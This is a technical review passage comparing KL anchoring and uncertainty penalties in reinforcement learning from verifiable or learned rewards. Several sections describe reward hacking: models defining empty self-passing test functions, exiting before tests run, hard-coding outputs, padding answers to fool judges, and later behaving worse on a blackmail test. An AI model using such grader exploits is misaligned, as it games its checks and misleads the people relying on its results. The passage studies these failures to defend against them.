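DAPO removes the KL penalty on the grounds that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point anyway. The recipe raised a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-32B, from near 0% to 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition. DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same model and twice as many training steps. But DAPO's table of results doesn't isolate the effect of removing the penalty. It starts from plain GRPO at 30% and adds other changes one by one. The largest gain, 8 points, came from discarding problems that the policy always or never solves.

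Hu and colleagues tested the KL penalty by training three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with a KL term in the loss, one with KL subtracted from the reward, and one with neither. The version with neither had the highest average score on three benchmarks and gave the longest answers. The researchers also say that the penalty slowed training, used computing power and needed tuning.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's model, describes a similar test by Skywork-OR1's developers. With a KL term, their policy's divergence from the reference soon fell toward zero and its AIME score stopped improving. Two other projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, kept the term and still improved their models substantially.

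Long answers make the KL penalty large. DAPO allows answers of up to 20,480 tokens. If the policy departs from the reference by 0.05 nats per token, an answer of that length accumulates 1,024 nats. Even with $\beta=0.001$, the penalty is then 1.024, slightly more than the one point that a correct answer earns in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*.

These comparisons measured accuracy on problems with known answers, where the proxy reward and the true reward are nearly the same. They show how much the anchor reduces accuracy, but they could hardly have shown any benefit from it.

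Developers who publish their methods differ on whether to use a KL penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the models trained without the penalty, and Kimi among those whose developers kept it for stability. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model whose first stage of training includes a KL term. Other developers disclose less. DAPO's developers complain that OpenAI's announcement of o1 and DeepSeek's report on R1 leave out key training details.

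### Clipping is not an anchor

Both recipes keep PPO's clipped update, which limits how far the policy moves on one batch of answers from the policy that wrote them. In the usual setting, a token in a good answer stops contributing to the update once it is 1.2 times as likely as when it was written. Under this limit, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% is effectively unrestricted, and the policy's answers soon became nearly identical. DAPO therefore raises the limit to 1.28, and *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also raises it for the same reason.

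The updated policy generates the next batch, and the clipping limit then applies relative to that policy. If a token's probability can grow by a factor of 1.28 per batch, it can rise from 1% to over 50% in 16 batches. The clipped update doesn't pull the policy back toward the model it started from.

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, clipping has no effect on the policy because Hu and colleagues make only one policy update per batch. At that update, the current policy is still the one that generated the answers, so every ratio is 1. The distance from the starting model depends only on the learning rate, the number of steps and the rewards. A short run gives some protection, since Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that without the penalty a policy may drift into incoherent or irrelevant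 text.

### What the anchor preserves

The exact solution of the anchored objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. A pass-or-fail checker gives every accepted answer the same reward, so this factor is the same for all of them. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe the result as a filter that makes accepted answers more likely but keeps their relative probabilities as they were in the reference model. *GARDO* (2025) derives the same property for image generators.

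Suppose a model answers two coding problems, and one time in 10,000 it writes an exploit, a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. A pass earns 1 point.

| Problem | Correct before training | Exploit before training | Exploit at $\beta=0.2$ | Exploit at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Hard | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1.5% | 64% |

Honest solutions displace the exploit on the easy problem. But on the hard problem, exploits make up 91% of the accepted answers from the start, so any training that raises the pass rate mostly raises the exploit rate. An anchor therefore protects best against exploits on tasks the model can already do honestly.

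With a checker that never rejects a correct answer, true accuracy on any single problem at the anchored optimum also rises whenever the pass rate does. A learned reward model doesn't give this guarantee. If $p$ is the share of answers the checker accepts and $q$ is the share of those that are exploits, true accuracy is $p(1-q)$, and $q$ can't change at the anchored optimum. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines reward hacking as $q$ growing fast enough to lower accuracy while $p$ rises. For example, if $p$ goes from 67% to 90% and $q$ from 30% to 50%, the reward improves but accuracy falls from 47% to 45%.

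### An exploitable grader

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested the penalty with a real loophole. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that runs a function called `run_tests`. The policy can define this function itself, and the grader accepts any version that runs without an error, so an empty test earns full reward. The table gives percentages under the system prompt (the standing instruction to the model) that they used in training:

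| Training | Accuracy | Wrong answers with a self-passing test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 0.0 |
| GRPO without KL | 45.4 ± 6.3 | 49.8 ± 7.8 |
| GRPO with KL | 40.7 ± 1.8 | 0.0 |
| GRPO with KL under the default prompt only | 44.2 ± 3.8 | 0.2 ± 0.4 |

The KL penalty eliminated the exploit but apparently reduced the gain in accuracy by over half. The loss of accuracy is much less certain than the elimination of the exploit, because the accuracy differences are within the spread between runs.

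The penalty probably produced the zero by keeping the policy from writing the exploit often enough to learn it. If so, a longer run might still learn it. The filter alone doesn't explain the zero, because with the penalty weight of 0.05 and a reward of 1, the anchored optimum would multiply the odds of a passing answer by about 485 million, enough to make even a very rare exploit common on problems the model can't solve.

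In the last row, Zhao and colleagues trained the policy under a prompt about programming but computed the KL divergence on answers it wrote without any system prompt. This works because an exploit learned in one context spreads to others. Without KL, the policy exploited the grader 53.6% of the time even under a prompt that forbade it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* restricts even less, penalizing changes in how the model predicts the words of the prompt but not the response. This kept exploit rates under 3% on three tasks where ordinary training reached up to 100%. An anchor may therefore not have to restrict the answers themselves, where it interferes with learning.

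### When the anchor preserves mistakes

The filter describes an ideal optimum, but real training takes small steps on a network that shares its parameters across problems, so learning one problem affects the others. Li and colleagues studied this in a network with 101,706 parameters, small enough that they could compute the probability of every answer. It learned 64 single-digit multiplications with 100 possible two-digit answers. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. In some versions every problem had its own wrong answer, and in others many or all problems shared one, but the number of checker errors stayed the same.

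Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 37 for 6 × 7 but for no other problem. Whenever the model answers 37 to another problem, it gets no reward, and training makes 37 less likely. Because the model uses the same parameters for all problems, 37 also becomes less likely for 6 × 7. If the checker accepts 37 for every problem, training on any of them makes 37 more likely.

Before training, about 13% of the accepted probability was on wrong answers. Training without a KL penalty cut this to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer. When all problems had the same wrong answer, the figure averaged 16%, though single runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With GRPO, it rose by 66 percentage points. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems with the same wrong answer no longer mattered.

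Li and colleagues then added a KL penalty to the version with a separate wrong answer for each problem. At a weight of 0.3, the share of accepted probability on wrong answers returned to its original 13%, and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821. That share limits accuracy to about 0.87 even if every answer passes, and the penalty also leaves some probability on answers that fail. They conclude that the penalty helps only if the reference model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix that training would reach without the penalty.

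This is a toy model with deliberately planted wrong answers. The benefit of unpenalized training also depended on the learning rate. At the two highest rates, training made even the separate wrong answers more common. Still, the result shows that slower training is not the only possible downside of using a KL penalty as a safeguard.

### Resetting the reference

A compromise is to keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. In theory this is the same as using a weaker penalty. Each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ again, so after $i$ rounds

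$$\pi_i(a)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{i\,\hat r(a)/\beta},$$

which is the optimum for a fixed penalty of weight $\beta/i$. Ten rounds at $\beta=0.1$ should end where one long run at 0.01 does.

In practice, no fixed weight that Ackermann and colleagues tried matched the resets when they trained models to summarize Reddit posts with a learned reward model. For Pythia 1B, a gold reward model scored 62% of summaries above a reference summary with a fixed penalty and 78% with resets. Resets raised that share by 8 and 16 points for two other models, and it stayed at about 82% for the fourth.

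The paper attributes the difference to the path that training takes. After each reset, the reward climbed quickly and the gradient (the slope of the average reward with respect to the network's parameters) became steep. Once the reward leveled off, the slope decreased, and so did the reward model's error on the policy's own answers. The next round therefore started from a policy that the reward model scored more accurately. A weaker or fading penalty has the same theoretical endpoint but lacks these periods of leveling off between resets. This explanation fits the measurements, though they show only that the slope and the error moved together. Resets also did no better than a fixed penalty on a second task, following instructions, where the largest model won 49% of comparisons when trained with resets and 53% when trained with a fixed reference.

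### Penalizing a steep reward

If steepness is the problem, one can penalize it directly. Gradient regularization maximizes

$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the policy's parameters, $J$ for its average proxy reward and $\gamma$ for the weight of the penalty. The argument is that the true reward should change little between similar answers. If a slight change in the policy causes a large change in the proxy, the proxy is probably wrong there. The method needs a second gradient calculation, which lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in their math runs, but writing the answers already took 7.4 seconds.

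Ackermann and colleagues compared it with a KL penalty on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In half the runs a rule checked the answers, and in the other half a small language model that knew the correct answer graded them. The table shows true accuracy in percent:

| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
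| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Dropping the KL penalty did no harm when the rule supplied the reward, and it helped the smaller model. The larger model collapsed without a penalty when the judge supplied the reward. In such runs, the policy had learned to fool the judge by adding superfluous brackets and HTML tags. The 2025 recipes dropped the penalty while training with rule-based rewards, and their results don't carry over to training with a judge.

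Gradient regularization resembles an uncertainty penalty that uses the steepness of the proxy reward to estimate its likely error. It has the same weakness as an ensemble whose members agree on a mistake, because the proxy reward can be flat where it is wrong. For example, once nearly every answer contains a self-passing test, nearly every answer earns full reward, and small changes to the policy don't affect the reward. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favor such flat regions, although they didn't observe this. Their theory also assumes continuous actions, whereas in arithmetic, changing a single digit can make a right answer wrong.

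### Random errors and loopholes

A rule gives the same verdict every time, so there is no measurement noise to cause the optimizer's curse. Even a noisy checker may do little harm. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which random errors in up to 20% of verdicts lowered the final score by less than one point. Random errors average out because no single strategy exploits them.

A loophole that works on every problem can do more damage than the same number of separate errors. Li and colleagues gave their checker two sets of errors, one wrong answer accepted on all 64 problems and 64 separate wrong answers, and repaired one set at a time. Each repair removed 64 errors, but accuracy reached 0.987 after repairing the shared error and 0.909 after repairing the separate ones. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The number of errors in a checker is therefore a poor predictor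 of how much damage they will do. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares deliberately flawed checkers with an exact one and finds that a checker that accepts answers too readily reduced true reward in every replication.

Code offers many such loopholes. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems that had wrong tests and came with hints about how to cheat. In the runs that learned to cheat, the model ended up cheating nearly 100% of the time, either by ending the program before any test ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs. These models also behaved worse in unrelated tests, such as one that offers a chance to blackmail someone, while models trained with the loopholes closed did not. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), where the policy can edit the test file, two models exploited this loophole almost every time when the training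 prompt pointed to it.

An uncertainty penalty would help only if it were large for answers that fool the checker. Running the same checker five times gives the same verdict each time, so the penalty would be zero. Five separately written test suites would be more useful. Requiring a program to pass all five amounts to using the lowest score, as in the reward-model ensembles, and a program that hard-codes one suite's outputs would fail the others. But a program that exits before the tests start could still pass all five if each suite counts a clean exit as a pass.

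Pessimism can help more when the grader is a learned model, although the choice of worst case matters. In tests by Wang and colleagues, ordinary GRPO peaked at a gold score of 1.27, above the policy trained on worst-case reward and below the one trained on worst-case regret. With a pass-or-fail checker, their regret rule would spread the policy evenly over all accepted answers, as long as the assumed reward error is not too large. This would keep the policy from settling on a single exploit, but the rule treats an exploit and an honest solution alike when both earn the same reward.

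## When one penalty can replace the other

The cases so far seldom compared the two penalties on equal terms. The robot benchmarks also differed in their networks, and the recipes for reasoning models had no uncertainty penalty at all. A made-up problem with three actions allows a cleaner comparison:

| Action | Reference probability | Estimated reward | Error bar | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
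| A | 90% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| B | 5% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| C | 5% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

B is a good action that the reference policy rarely takes, and C is a bad action whose estimated reward is far too high. The next table gives the average true reward under each rule, first with these error bars and then with every error bar set to 0.30.

| Rule | Error bars as above | All error bars 0.30 |
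|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Highest estimate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=1$ | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=0.2$ | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Estimate minus error bar | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Both penalties, $\beta=0.2$ | 0.55 | 0.42 |

Subtracting the original error bars leaves A with 0.45, B with 0.75 and C with 0.35, so the policy chooses B. The error bar for C is too small, since the estimate is off by 0.85, but any error bar above 0.20 would have put C below B.

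The KL penalty treats B and C the same, because the reference policy takes them equally often. C has the higher estimate, so it gains more probability than B at every $\beta$. At $\beta=0.2$, C's probability rises to 30% and B's to only 14%. No KL weight does better than the reference policy in this example.

With equal error bars, the uncertainty penalty lowers every score by the same amount and the policy takes C again, however large $\kappa$ is. The KL penalty doesn't use the error bars, so its results stay the same, and a strongly anchored policy still earns 0.49.

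### When rare means uncertain

The original error bars are unlikely to have come from a record of the reference policy's choices, because that record would include about as many tries of B as of C. If the data did come from such a record, an action's error bar would be proportional to $1/\sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$, because rarer actions get fewer tries. Zhao and colleagues make the same point for problems with few enough states and actions to list, where their measure of squared uncertainty is the inverse of how often the reference policy visits a state and takes an action there.

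If the error bar for A is 0.05, the error bars for B and C are now both 0.21. The uncertainty penalty selects C with $\kappa=1$ and A with $\kappa$ above about 2.8. It never selects B, and like the KL penalty, it can only trade off the usual action, A, against the overrated one, C.

The two penalties therefore act alike when uncertainty is high exactly where the reference policy rarely goes, as in χPO.

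A KL penalty is a weaker substitute than χPO's chi-squared penalty. According to the summary of earlier results in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), KL anchoring without an uncertainty penalty needs either data that cover every policy or a number of samples that can grow exponentially with $1/\beta$. Adding an uncertainty penalty reduces this to polynomial growth and requires coverage of only one good policy. (These results measure success by the anchored objective, not by true reward alone.)

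The exponential is plausible given how far the policy can move. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL-anchored optimum can make an action up to $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does, which is 2.7 times for $\beta=1$ and 22,000 times for $\beta=0.1$. Error bars can therefore be unnecessary when the KL anchor is strong, but they matter a lot when it is weak.

### When only one of them helps

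The uncertainty penalty is better when good actions are rare under the reference policy but well measured, as B is in the original example. This happened in the gridworld when the dataset mixed a few expert demonstrations with many random moves. A large dataset can produce the same situation, since an action chosen in only 5% of 10,000 tries has still been tried 500 times.

Anchoring is better when the error bars are uninformative. For example, rerunning the exploitable code grader gives the same result every time, so variation between runs can't reveal the exploit, but a KL penalty kept the policy from learning it.

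Anchoring is also better when the reward omits something that the reference policy respects, as with the stock traders whose habits limit the harm a quantilizer can do. Suppose C really earns a proxy reward of 0.95 but causes 0.85 of harm that the proxy leaves out. More data will shrink C's error bar to zero without lowering its estimated reward, so the uncertainty penalty will select C no matter how large $\kappa$ is.

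*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) states the assumption that some function of the uncertainty bounds how wrong the reward is. An uncertainty penalty needs this assumption to hold to handle such cases. The paper's method measures the spread of an ensemble of value networks and the disagreement among human annotators. Disagreement among annotators about a harm would reveal it, but if none of them notices the harm, they agree and both measures stay low.

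### Copying the reference where data are thin

Some methods use uncertainty to decide where to follow the reference policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (SPIBB; Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) gives the simplest rule. It counts how often the dataset contains each action in each state. If the count is below a threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy copies the reference policy's probability for that action. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold. In a variant, the policy may take an action below the threshold less often than the reference policy does, but never more often.

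Laroche and colleagues illustrate both versions with four actions:

| Estimated value | Reference probability | Enough data? | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | no | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | yes | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | yes | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | 20% | no | 20% | 20% |

The last action has the highest estimate, but there is too little evidence for it, so it stays at 20%.

The same rule does well in both versions of the three-action example if error bars replace counts. With a cutoff of 0.2, C keeps its 5% and B gets the other 95% in the first version, for an average reward of 0.765. In the second version, where all the error bars are 0.30, the policy copies the reference everywhere, for an average reward of 0.495. But if the cutoff were above 0.30, the policy would rely on all three estimates in the second version and choose C.

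SPIBB comes with a guarantee relative to the reference policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy is worse than the reference by at most

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}}-(\text{predicted improvement}),$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. The proof needs the reference policy to have collected the data. The record then shows how its rare actions turn out on average, in its own mix, even if no single one of them has enough tries to be judged separately.

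The formula is useless as a practical guide to the threshold. For example, with 25 states, four actions, $\gamma=0.95$, $V_{\max}=1$, a 5% chance of failure and a predicted improvement of zero, limiting the loss to 0.1 requires about 33 million tries of each action in each state. The experiments worked with thresholds of around 5 to 20.

### SPIBB against an uncertainty penalty

Laroche and colleagues compared SPIBB with RaMDP, a method that subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions. Their first test was a gridworld of 25 squares, where the reference policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They repeated the test with 100,000 random datasets.

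RaMDP matched the SPIBB variant on average, but only at one penalty weight, 0.003. At 0.002 or less, it behaved like a method without a penalty. At 0.004 or more, the policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where the data were densest, instead of heading for the goal. SPIBB doesn't penalize copying the reference policy, but an uncertainty penalty applies to every uncertain step, including those the reference policy would take, so staying put can score best.

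The averages also hid some very poor runs. In the worst 1% of runs with small datasets, RaMDP did worse than the reference policy even at its best penalty weight, while the SPIBB variant still outperformed the reference policy.

In randomly generated tasks, the ranking of the methods depended on the quality of the reference policy. When the reference policy was poor, RaMDP and the unpenalized method did best, and SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. Only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs when the reference policy was nearly optimal. Laroche and colleagues also tested the methods in the gridworld with data collected by a random policy instead of the reference policy. SPIBB still did best, although low thresholds were no longer completely safe on the smallest datasets.

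They also trained a neural network to steer a simulated helicopter, using approximate counts based on the distance to recorded states. SPIBB improved on the reference policy on average, and with a threshold of 8 or more it also did so in the worst tenth of runs. None of the RaMDP weights they tried worked. This is a rare direct comparison of the two approaches with a neural network, though it covers only one task.

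A hard threshold treats nine tries and eleven tries very differently. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) instead weights each change in an action's probability by that action's uncertainty and limits the total. In the three-action example, moving all of A's probability to B would add 0.9 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.09 to this total, and moving it to C would add 0.585. This is anchoring with a distance that depends on the error bars. In the paper's tests at a threshold of 10, this method improved on SPIBB in both safety and average performance.

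### Handing control back during learning

SPIBB works from a fixed dataset. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, apply a similar idea to a robot that keeps learning while it acts. The robot has to keep its total cost, from collisions for example, below a budget $d$. Its reference policy is safe but mediocre, and comes from a simulator or from old data. At step $t$ the learned policy may take action $a_t$ only if

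$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far. $Q_c$ is the predicted cost of taking the action and following the reference policy afterwards, plus an uncertainty penalty for every step. If the condition fails, the reference policy chooses the action.

Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the budget is 25, the cost so far is 15 and the predicted further cost is 6. An uncertainty penalty of 2 brings the total to 23, so the robot goes ahead. A penalty of 5 brings it to 26, which exceeds the budget, so the reference policy takes over. This method runs on real hardware, unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent with a mentor.

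The learned policy trains in a learned simulator. An imagined episode ends wherever the reference policy would have to take over, and the final reward is a cautious estimate of the reward the reference policy would collect from there. The learned policy therefore avoids these points if it can safely get more reward another way. Wendl and colleagues also add the ensemble's disagreement to the reward as an exploration bonus, so disagreement counts against an action in the safety test but in its favor during planning.

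Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the robot stays within its expected cost budget in every episode. They also prove that its cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Both proofs assume that the reference policy is safe and that the error bars cover the true physics.

The reference policy affects the robot's performance early in training more than its final performance. In a navigation task, three reference policies with different degrees of caution all led to near-optimal performance. In other tasks, the robot needed the reference policy less as training went on, whereas a fixed KL penalty would have kept pulling it toward that policy.

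In five simulated tasks where the physics differed from what the reference policy had trained on, the method always stayed within the budget. It matched or beat every competing method that also stayed within the budget. Wendl and colleagues then trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tires. Over five runs, the car's policy ended up with about twice the reward of its reference policy and stayed within the budget throughout.

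The choice of fallback still affects how quickly the robot learns. In another navigation task, a simple hand-written braking rule also kept the robot safe, but the robot learned more slowly than with a competent reference policy because it could learn little from braking.

The car experiment also shows that an uncertainty penalty can help produce the reference policy that anchoring needs. In one version, Wendl and colleagues used MOPO's uncertainty penalty to train the reference policy on about ten minutes of driving data. A team without a trusted policy may be able to train one this way if its uncertainty estimates are good enough.

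### Checking the error bars

A team with both a reference policy and an ensemble can test whether disagreement within the ensemble rises with distance from the reference policy, and whether this disagreement predicts errors on newly labeled data. For a language model, the team can measure distance by the log of an answer's density ratio.

| | Disagreement predicts error | Disagreement doesn't predict error |
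|---|---|---|
| **Rises with distance** | either penalty may do | it only measures distance, so anchor directly |
| **Doesn't rise with distance** | use the uncertainty penalty | it carries no useful information, so anchor |

Penalizing uncertainty changes nothing if the uncertainty is the same for every answer, so it makes sense to check first that disagreement varies between answers. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024), ten identically trained reward models gave nearly the same score to some answers and disagreed widely about others. Constant offsets between the models cause part of such a spread, so it is safer to measure how much the models disagree about the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt.

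In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested how well disagreement picks out the worst tenth of imagined steps in learned simulators for two of the D4RL robots. Disagreement ranked a bad step above an ordinary one 90% of the time when "bad" meant a large prediction error, and 79% of the time when it meant far from the recorded data. Some steps were far from the data but still accurate, and an uncertainty penalty lets a policy use them. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may be why such methods work.

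How well disagreement predicts error can depend on where the test data come from. On HalfCheetah data collected by other policies, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.82 (1 would mean identical rankings, 0 no relation). In a harder test, Lu and colleagues trained policies without a penalty, selected those whose returns the learned simulator overestimated most, and replayed their imagined steps in the real simulator. The correlation fell to 0.61 for HalfCheetah, but for Hopper it was 0.79 in both tests.

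New labels for a reward model should therefore come from answers that optimization has selected, such as the highest-scoring of many samples, not just from held-out preference data. With 100 labels, a correlation below about 0.2 is hard to distinguish from zero.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports a simpler measure than a correlation, a reward model's error on the half of the samples where it is most confident. Existing methods generally beat random selection of samples on this kind of measure, but not consistently across datasets.

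*RewardUQ* counts confident mistakes, where the score ranges of two answers don't overlap and people prefer the lower-scoring one. No method it compared was best in every case, and the size and prior training of the underlying network mattered most. It tested the methods on held-out preferences, not in the harder setting of reinforcement learning.

Labels can also show whether the errors are mostly in one direction. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) examines process reward models, which estimate from a partial solution how likely the final answer is to be right. These models consistently overestimated the chance of success, more so on harder problems and when weaker models wrote the solutions. Recalibrating them removed most of this bias. Because the bias varies with the policy model and the tasks, a team that changes either should collect new labels.

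Even good results on both tests may not hold when conditions change. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three networks to predict what happens when a robot pushes a block. Under familiar conditions, the rank correlation between the networks' disagreement and their one-step prediction error was 0.56. When the floor became slippery, the error rose to 2.8 times its previous size, but disagreement fell by about a quarter. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

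The networks hardly used the block's response to a push, so their predictions still agreed when that response changed. Comparing each prediction with the next camera image worked better, because the error doubled on the slippery floor. This error appears too late to prevent the first mistake, but a robot could use it to return control to the reference policy before the next one.

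## When both penalties fail together

Both penalties fail in the three-action example if the overrated action, C, is common under the reference policy and its estimate looks as reliable as the others. Suppose the error bar for C shrinks from 0.60 to 0.05 and the reference policy takes C half the time:

| Action | Reference probability | Estimated reward | Error bar | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
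| A | 45% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| B | 5% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| C | 50% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

| Rule | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.315 |
| Estimate minus error bar | 0.10 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=1$ | 0.27 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=0.2$ | 0.16 |
| Both penalties, $\beta=0.2$ | 0.16 |

With equal error bars, the uncertainty penalty still selects C. The anchor does little to prevent this, because a policy that always takes C is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, away from the reference policy. With $\beta=0.2$, the anchored policy's probability of taking C rises to 88%. Adding the uncertainty penalty doesn't change that policy, because the equal error bars cancel. SPIBB's rule of copying the reference where error bars are large also fails, because no error bar reaches the cutoff of 0.2.

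A stronger anchor helps only up to a point. At every KL weight, the policy earns less than the reference policy's 0.315, and the reference policy takes the bad action half the time.

### How the two come to share a flaw

A language model's reference policy and its reward model often depend on the same people's judgments. In their dialogue experiments, Eisenstein and colleagues trained the reward models on raters' choices between answers and fine-tuned the reference policy on the preferred answers from the same dataset. If those raters liked some kind of bad answer, the reference policy would give it often and every reward model would score it highly, as with C.

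*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that raters tend to pick the longer of two answers and that they reward sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, measured a preference for familiar-sounding text. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, the raters tended to give the higher helpfulness score to the answer that a pretrained language model was more likely to write.

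Suppose, as that paper does, that the reward model adds $\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ to the true reward $r(a)$. The anchored optimum then becomes

$$\pi^*(a)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

The exponent on the reference probability is now greater than 1, so training makes common answers even more common. For example, if the reference policy gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time, and $\alpha$ is five times $\beta$, then the anchored policy gives the first one 92% of the time. An uncertainty penalty based on counts wouldn't help, because common answers also have the most data. The usual result is just a repetitive chatbot, but training would presumably make popular misconceptions more common in the same way.

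Both models can also inherit a flaw from a shared pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the reward model built on Google's Gemma scores variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scores variations of "Freedom" highest. The underlying language models differ in the same direction.

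In experiments by Christian and colleagues, about 100,000 preference pairs were enough to mostly close the gap between these two families, but not the gap between either of them and a third, Qwen. They conclude that work on KL regularization addresses only half the problem, because the reward is biased too. The tests use one-word answers, and preferring "freedom" to "love" is not really an error. The results still show that a reward model's scores partly reflect something other than its raters' choices.

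According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models also slightly favor text from the model they were built on. Developers have a reason to accept this bias, since earlier work found that RLHF did better when the policy and the reward model shared a base model. *One Bias After Another* (2026), which cites that work, suggests that a preference for a familiar style could explain part of the improvement.

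### What a larger ensemble converges to

A larger ensemble doesn't remove a bias that all its models share. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) compare two KL-anchored policies. One is optimized for the mean score of $n$ reward models from separate runs of one training procedure, and the other for $\bar r$, the average of all the reward models that the procedure could produce. The expected gap between the two policies' true rewards shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

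If the procedure is unbiased, $\bar r$ is the true reward, and the ensemble's policy approaches the best anchored policy as models are added. In the altered example with $\beta=0.2$, that policy would earn 0.55. If the models overrate C by 0.85 on average, the ensemble's policy instead approaches one that earns 0.16. Using a hundred times as many models cuts the bound on the remaining gap to a tenth but doesn't change the policy being approached.

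The theorem is a poor guide to how many models one needs, because the worst-case constant in the underlying bound is about 110,000 for rewards of at most 1 and $\beta=0.2$. The theorem also covers only the mean of the scores, not rules that subtract their spread.

Comparing the models' scores can't reveal the bias either, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Five models that overrate C by 0.85 therefore produce the same scores as five accurate models would if C were worth 0.95. Telling these cases apart requires outside information, such as answers of known quality.

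### The same collapse with four evaluators

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, without using the correct answers. An evaluator model read each solution along with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". At first this worked about as well as training with the correct answers, and accuracy rose from roughly 30% to over 90%. Much later in training, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. By then, the solutions kept repeating the final answer and claiming that it was the only logical conclusion.

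They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model in training and fixed versions of Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral models. This smoothed the reward, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. Most of the evaluators accepted the same empty reasoning.

Averaging logarithms is already a fairly pessimistic rule. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 99% and the fourth puts it at 1%, the solution gets the same reward as if all four had put it at 31%. A confident rejection by any one evaluator would therefore have greatly reduced the reward, yet the policy still found solutions that received a high one.

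The experiment doesn't test both penalties together, because the stated training objective has no KL term and the reward doesn't subtract the evaluators' disagreement. A KL penalty might have delayed or prevented the collapse. But Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with both an ensemble and a KL penalty, and those policies also exploited flaws that all the reward models shared.

### Rare errors, new situations and long tasks

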